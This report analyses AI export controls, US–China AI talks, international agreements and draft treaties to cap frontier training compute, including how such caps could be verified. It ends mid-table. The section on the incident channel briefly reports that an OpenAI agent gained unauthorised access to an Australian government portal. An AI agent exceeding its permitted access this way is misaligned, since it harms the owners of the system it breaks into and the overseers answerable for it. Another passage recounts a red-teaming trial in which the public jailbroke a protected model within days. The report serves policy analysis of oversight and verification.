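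China rejected the accusation the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that its commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

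Chinese documents support part of the American case. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. It is harder to establish how much this contributed to Chinese models. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It says DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later.

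Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because the copier needs only an account and far less computing power than the original developer used. The agencies describe a breach of the American companies' terms of use, and they advise those companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers. But a company that depends on copying has trouble taking the lead. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that China can "never get ahead" for this reason. If he is right, a slowdown by American developers would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from them, which weakens the argument that American restraint would let China win.

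### Do the controls slow China or help its chip industry?

Supporters of the controls want to deny Chinese developers computing power while it matters most. The compute estimates suggest that the controls are working, at least in part. Chinese companies are also willing to rent computing power abroad, buy chips from smugglers and copy American models, which suggests that they cannot get enough chips at home.

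Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in early 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Both men had sales to protect, but they could still be right. Chinese customers who would have chosen Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how limited computing power and government policy have also led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

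Beijing's restrictions on the H200 count against a simple version of either argument. China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, and when Washington offered it a much better chip, it turned most of the supply away, so renewed sales probably would not have persuaded it to give up its own industry. The decision also suggests that Beijing is willing to accept a shortage now to gain independence later. Through 2026, the controls appear to have reduced China's access to computing power by more than Chinese factories could make up for. Whether that lasts depends mostly on how soon those factories can do without ASML's best machines.

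### From denial to a mutual limit

At the December hearing on the chip controls, the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that neither losing the AI race nor sitting it out was an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang agreed that America must win. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, called for limits on AI development in general, but export controls cannot impose them. The January 2026 rule even protected American developers' chip supply by requiring exporters to serve them first.

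The race as a whole has not slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In Richardson's equation, the controls raise the cost of a build-up only for China and do not affect the competition among American companies.

Still, governments could use many of the same tools to limit both sides. Officials already have a common measure of chip performance, laboratories that check it and a threshold for data centres. Exporters must report how many chips they sell in the United States, and the January rule already caps sales to China, although the cap rises with American purchases. To make the limits mutual, Washington would have to license large purchases at home, and both governments would have to accept checks on their own companies. Some draft treaties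 would start by registering chips.

China would have little reason to trust a tracking system that an American company designed to enforce American sanctions. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Limits that work through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML also do not reach Chinese-made chips, so a mutual limit will depend more on inspections inside China as Huawei's output grows. The controls have themselves created some of the pressure to replace American chips.

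## What governments have agreed with one another about AI

Governments have negotiated one treaty on AI in general and several looser agreements. As of early December 2026, none of them limits what a company may develop, how much compute it may use or when it may release a model. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would set such limits, but no government has agreed to one.

| Agreement | Participants | What governments promised | What companies must do |
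|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European and other states, including the United States | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used | Whatever each government decides |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, at the invitation of Britain and South Korea | Nothing binding | Publish safety frameworks and halt work that is too dangerous, voluntarily |
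| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | UN General Assembly | To hold talks and receive scientific reports | Nothing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | To exchange views and set up a channel for incidents | Nothing |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | United States and China | To keep humans involved in military decisions | Nothing directly |

### The Council of Europe convention

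The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. State parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for instance by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain.

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 requires each government to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose between applying the convention's own rules and "taking other appropriate measures". The government declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

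The treaty's wording on private companies was a compromise. The United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a country chose to include its companies. Britain and Canada were among the governments that supported this position. The European Commission, which was completing its own AI law that applied to companies, wanted the treaty to cover them too, as did campaign groups. The final text covers private companies in principle, which satisfied the Commission, but a government that prefers voluntary guidelines can argue that these are its "appropriate measures". The Outer Space Treaty is stricter, since it requires governments to authorise and supervise private launches.

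Another clause, which matters more for a race to build better models, exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a much more powerful model without coming under the convention.

Ten parties signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on the day it opened for signature, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. China has not signed. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. None had ratified it by mid-2025.

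### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, only recently began regular talks on AI. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

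Each government published its own account of the results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), is nearly identical but replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use this term, although it does not appear in the Chinese text.

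Neither text defines an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 17 November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

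The channel also depends on companies, because a government can pass on a warning only if it knows something has gone wrong, and the developer will often know first. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If a similar agent broke into a Chinese system, the US government might have to rely on its developer to explain what had happened. The September texts do not require either government to make its companies report such events, so any duty to report them would have to come from national law.

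### What happened in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, described his plans for the next exchange on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. Sharing test methods could help companies as well as regulators, but it would not oblige a company to run the tests or hold back a model that failed them.

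Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented computing took effect. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no new agreement on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal, but neither government has published one. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology.

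The clearest result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a machine-generated list. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

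If the two governments apply it, they can do so largely as customers. A defence ministry can require human approval in its own procedures and in its contracts with AI suppliers, much as the naval powers changed their orders for battleships. The supplier could still sell the same model to everyone else and train a stronger one.

### The Seoul commitments

An earlier agreement did cover development, but companies rather than governments made the promises. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

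Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. Governments have made no promise this strong to one another about AI. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and the commitments included no penalties.

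Most of the leading developers published frameworks, but in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) reports the company's explanation that such commitments do not work when competitors have not made equivalent ones. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

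Anthropic had a commercial interest in dropping the pledge, but its argument is the one usually made for a rule that applies to everyone. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, replied that by this logic the company should be pushing harder for regulation. California and the European Union now require frontier developers by law to publish risk frameworks, which was the easier part of the Seoul commitments. The White House negotiated a separate voluntary accord with companies in September 2026.

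### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments, companies and others can discuss the findings at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

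Neither body can inspect a developer or demand its data. The panel's work could still matter if it gave governments a shared view of the dangers, as the international panel on ozone did in 1988. But ozone scientists could measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI comes from tests that companies run on their own models and may choose not to publish.

### What the chemical weapons inspectors cannot ask for

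The OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, has inspectors and 193 member states. In March 2026 it published a report on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Sofi, the report describes how AI tools help chemists model molecules, plan how to make them and predict their toxicity. The same tools could make it easier to design a chemical weapon.

AI companies already test for this danger. Anthropic has advertised for a manager to study what its models can do with chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly posted a similar job. The OPCW has the expertise to check such work and wants companies to cooperate. But Sofi points out that the OPCW cannot compel developers to disclose their test results, submit them for review, or consult it before releasing a model.

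The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban would cover a new poison designed by an AI model, but its declarations and the OPCW's routine inspections apply only to sites that handle certain chemicals, which a data centre does not. Members must also prohibit people on their territory from helping anyone to make chemical weapons, so a government could prosecute a company that did so deliberately. That would happen only after the event, and would not give the OPCW a right to see the company's tests beforehand.

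Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could amend it to cover AI developers, but a single negative vote at an amendment conference would block the change. It would be quicker for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, to require disclosure under its own law and share the information with the OPCW, which oversees the convention.

### Why the agreements ask so little

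The most common explanation is the rivalry between the United States and China. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could do so by domestic law, and that it currently prefers to do neither. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. Chinese chemical plants admit foreign inspectors, but losing a model's weights would be more serious than letting an inspector see a reactor, because whoever copied the weights would have the whole model. American drug companies had a similar fear about their engineered microbes.

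The rivalry also makes each government suspicious of calls for restraint. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. Both governments later softened their tone, but they still disagree about where the talks should lead. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward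 global governance". China risks little by supporting global rules while Washington refuses to negotiate them, so it is hard to know how firm that support is.

Chatham House also blames governments' reliance on companies' expertise. Regulators lack the staff and computing power to evaluate frontier models independently, and they often lack the legal authority to demand information. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week, according to Chatham House. This helps explain why governments have agreed on so few technical details, but not why they have agreed on no limits at all. Governments also relied on chemical companies' expertise in the ozone talks, but they still capped CFC production. They can also pass laws that give regulators the authority they lack.

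The wish to protect national companies explains more of governments' reluctance to regulate AI. France and Germany, which hoped to build up their own AI industries, successfully lobbied to weaken the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. Many countries without leading developers want access to American or Chinese technology and have little interest in rules that might jeopardize that access. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

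The Council of Europe convention helps separate these explanations. China did not take part in the negotiations, so the United States did not have to bargain with its main rival or admit Chinese inspectors. It still tried to keep private companies out of the treaty. Competition with China may have influenced the American position, but the obstacle in the negotiations was a disagreement among allies about regulating their own companies.

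### The case for starting with talks

Others see the modest agreements as a normal beginning. Analysts told the Associated Press that the September summit produced no major breakthrough but took noteworthy incremental steps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable. Fudan University (2026) judged that the May summit had moved discussion of AI into a more pragmatic framework, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

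Stricter agreements have sometimes followed soon after modest ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months later. The Montreal Protocol came only two years after a convention that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. An incident channel could also build a shared record of what goes wrong with AI models, which negotiators would need before agreeing on limits.

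But talks alone did not produce those limits. The superpowers had just come close to war over Cuba, and they were limiting their own weapons tests. The discovery of the ozone hole did more than the talks to win over DuPont. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, have discussed verification for decades without agreeing on inspections. Chatham House expects lasting rules on AI to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for governments than cooperating. The incident channel might give governments earlier warning of such a crisis, if their own laws require companies to report what they know.

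## Draft treaties to halt or cap frontier AI development

The most detailed draft treaty on AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Its members fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen articles. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing models.

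The draft conceded that governments were not ready to sign anything like it. The idea has since gained some support. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments in September 2026 as part of a proposed slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Three days later, lawmakers introduced a bill for a permanent American ban, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

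### Limits on training

The MIRI draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Companies could use up to 10²² FLOP in a run without permission. They would need approval before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

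A lower ceiling, 10²³, applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments could not prevent people from using those models, but the lower ceiling would keep developers from improving them much.

Leading companies already train models with compute well above these limits. DeepSeek's V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting compute instead, with a wide margin for error.

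### Registering and monitoring chips

To enforce the training limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is roughly a fiftieth of the one in the current American rule on rented computing. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and bring them into declared sites, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

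The threshold follows from how long a cluster needs to reach the training limits. The times below assume the chips run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column shows the draft's estimate of when authorities will have registered clusters of each size.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
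| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The biggest clusters are the most urgent to register, and they are the easiest to find because they need so much space and electricity. But the draft's own timetable puts the smallest clusters in the second year, long after the 120-day deadline.

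Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which requires far more communication between them than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

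The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, a stricter form of the Montreal Protocol's trade measures.

### What an American and a Chinese company would face

On the first day, an American company running a data centre with 100,000 H100s would report the site to the US government, and inspectors would arrive to make sure no chips left the building. The company would have to abandon any training run above the limit, but it could keep running its existing models for paying customers on the same chips, under constant monitoring.

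To train a medium-sized model, a company would have to submit its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that it used only methods on an approved list, and either side could refuse permission. The coalition's technical staff could demand copies of the model during and after training, and order the company to pause if the model began to look dangerous.

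A Chinese company would have the same duties. It would also have to register any smuggled chips it held, and it might be reluctant to admit having them. In return, it could buy American chips more easily than it can now, because members would normally approve chip sales to one another.

The draft is much stricter about chipmaking machines. Every sale, even within one country, would need consent from both the United States and China. China could therefore block an American chipmaker from buying a machine from an American supplier, and vice versa.

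Companies would have good reason to worry about their secrets. The draft requires the technical staff to protect confidential information, but also to pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, protected companies' secrets better, because the inspecting agency would tell governments about a declared training run only if it found a violation.

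### Restrictions on research

Limits on compute would not restrain AI development for long if researchers kept finding ways to use less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, the most a company could use without permission, would produce a model as capable as one that required 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

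The draft treaty restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Each country would create or empower an agency to tell researchers what the rules cover and to punish those who break them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work.

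In the United States these rules would face a constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen produces it. The courts have never settled whether that violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb.

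### Who would decide, and how they would punish violations

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto any decision, including one to order a challenge inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single government can block such an inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposed a council of 15 countries that could order an inspection by majority vote. The later draft omits that power to make the agreement more acceptable to the United States and China, whose participation is essential.

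To make up for this weakness, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers. Members would offer informants asylum, and a company could not use a non-disclosure agreement to silence an employee who reported a violation.

A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb a data centre in any country, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, although that article refers to an armed attack and training a model is not an armed attack. The draft cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

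These provisions would make it pointless for a company to move to a country outside the agreement, since it could not buy chips there and might be attacked. A member country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving.

### Earlier laws that bound private industry

Scher and colleagues argue that states have previously restricted private industry to meet treaty obligations. They cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and Congress's changes to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol. They also point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present.

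These examples show that Congress can impose a treaty's rules on companies and that officials can watch a private site continuously. They are weaker evidence on whether Congress would stop an industry from developing its main product. Chemical companies kept their profitable products, and the largest CFC makers had substitutes to sell. The inspectors at nuclear plants also work for the American government, whereas the draft would bring in inspectors from China.

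The timetable is another problem. Congress took about 18 months to pass the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, so to meet a 120-day deadline, it would have to pass an AI law before the agreement took effect. The draft does ask governments to start tracking chips in advance, and it suggests reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations and information exchanges.

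### A five-year limit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) focuses on how such an agreement should end. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute. It found that none of the comparable treaties it surveyed, including the naval, nuclear and ozone agreements, stated what would count as success and so end the treaty.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it lapse. MIRI's agreement would have no expiry date.

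A government could leave Finke's agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose that period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members would have time to respond.

Finke expects companies to put great effort into meeting, on paper, the conditions for ending the cap, whether or not their models have become safe. A model can also pass a test and still be vulnerable. In one trial the paper describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. If the cap had a fixed end date, developers that expected it to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race again.

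Finke's cap would slow AI development but not halt it, because researchers could keep improving their methods. If the threefold annual gain continued for five years, a company training at the cap would get results that would have required about 240 times as much compute at the start.

### Inspections without an accusation

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari ask who should verify compliance with an AI treaty, but leave open what it should limit. Their proposal came out of a workshop held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Parties to two-state treaties nearly always inspected each other, and used inspectors from an international institution 5 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for treaties with more members. Such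 institutions also relied far more on remote monitoring.

One proposal is for a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, especially in how it involves industry. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that companies chose to share. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked suspicious or a member requested a visit.

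Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. No government would have to accuse another, which matters because governments have never requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The automatic trigger would also avoid the veto in MIRI's draft. But the proposal does not yet specify what counts as unusual. An overly sensitive trigger would send inspectors to companies with innocent surges in demand, and a lax one would miss careful cheating. A government could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

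Staffing would be difficult too. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI changes so fast that the organisation would have to keep revising its inspection procedures, whereas chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997.

### Checking computations without revealing them

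An inspector who reads a company's training code might pass it to a competitor. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe how a company could prove what its chips had done without showing anyone the code.

While the data centre is working, its chips or network equipment would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the code and data. The string would not reveal the code or data, but it would stop matching them if the company later altered either. The company would then send the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and guarded together. Software there would confirm that the originals matched the string, test whether the work had followed the treaty's rules and release only the result.

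Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. The alternative is to fit a data centre's network with new devices, which might take only months to design and build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The device would not help to find undeclared clusters.

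Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Researchers still need to find out whether the security features of data-centre chips would withstand attacks by a hostile state, how to inspect the hardware reliably for tampering, and how two rival governments could build and protect a data centre that neither could spy on. Restrictions on research are even harder to check, because a small team with ordinary computers could break them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready for use and others may be undesirable.

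Even a system that worked well would reveal some sensitive information. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and that better AI will extract more from the same reports. Governments would share less for fear of this, which would make their rivals less certain and more inclined to demand intrusive checks.

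Governments, not engineers, would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they eventually agreed on left out underground tests, which most needed inspections.

Daley considers a more modest agreement that would require companies to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them, but would not limit the size of the runs. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that they could not secretly alter. Each government would get some warning of what the other was building. The leading country would have little reason to agree, however, if it thought a short lead could become permanent.

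### Would China keep its side of the agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts and regulators would enforce an AI treaty while China's leaders would ignore it. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, also expect that such agreements would never bind illiberal states. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme, which violated the Biological Weapons Convention, supports their suspicion, although the convention had no inspectors.

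MIRI replies that the United States would not have to trust China, because American inspectors would be in Chinese data centres and American intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. China already admits foreign inspectors to chemical and civilian nuclear plants, which is good evidence that it will admit them to declared sites. There is much less evidence that anyone could find a secret cluster of a few hundred chips.

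China's central government might also struggle to make local officials enforce the rules, since they gain from economic growth and may protect a successful local company. After 2013, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to shield their factories. Illegal CFC production later appeared in the same two provinces. Enforcement against air pollution improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which is some evidence that central inspections could help enforce AI rules too. But Beijing had its own reasons to want cleaner air, and it would have to want limits on AI as much for inspections to work as well.

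Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. MIRI's draft treaty would not keep China second, because it holds both countries to the same ceiling. That ceiling would also end the United States' lead, as MIRI admits in the draft, and many American opponents object to giving up that lead.

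Dodge and Hochberg cite chip smuggling and Chinese use of American cloud services as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services, but the same smuggling and cloud use would undermine that policy.

### Can a treaty limit a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg also call it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.

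The draft treaties count chips and computing operations, which partly avoids the problem of judging what each model is for. This is practical because the United States already uses similar measures in its export controls. It is much harder for inspectors to tell what a chip is doing once they have found it. Slowing the connections between chips might allow old models to run while hindering the training of new ones, but this depends on the training methods of 2025 and has not been tested as a way to enforce a treaty.

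McBride and Thierer doubt that companies would let monitors see their models and data, since some refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access. Those institutes had to rely on cooperation, whereas a law could require access, as American law does at chemical plants. The evidence that governments can compel access is therefore strong, but the method of protecting the secrets they would see is still being designed.

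### The lost profits

AI companies stand to lose far more than chemical companies did, because most of their capital spending is a bet on more powerful models. MIRI's draft would reduce their losses by letting them keep selling existing models. It also suggests that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise the owners' electricity. The US Constitution would require the government to compensate owners for any property it took outright.

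None of this would replace the profits that investors expect from future models. The draft's main answer is that no profit justifies even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that the fear is common among specialists, but it does not measure the risk. A government that thought the danger remote would have little reason to accept the cost.

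Some companies might accept a limit that also bound their competitors. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. They give up nothing by saying this while no agreement is on offer.

### Better software

The last objection is that progress in software makes any limit on compute less effective. The evidence for this comes largely from supporters of a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given result to about a seventh. Another advance on that scale could come without warning.

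The draft would let the head of the technical staff lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to agree to keep them lower. But each reduction would bring smaller and more numerous clusters under the rules. Eventually monitors would have to watch home computers, which the draft describes as undesirable and perhaps impossible. The plan therefore depends on the research ban, which is the part governments least know how to verify.

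Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute while it works on a problem, which a limit on training does not prevent. The MIRI draft assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to speed up AI research. Models have improved greatly since then. The draft warns that once models can automate a large part of that research, governments will have to control how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

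## National regulation of AI companies

As of early December 2026, the European Union, California and China have binding rules for companies that develop or offer the most capable AI models, and New York's are about to take effect. The American federal government relies on voluntary promises. None of these governments caps the compute a company may use or requires permission to train a larger model. The EU and China can keep a finished model off their markets. The California and New York rules mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents.

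| Rules | Trigger | Main duty | Largest penalty | Enforcer | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
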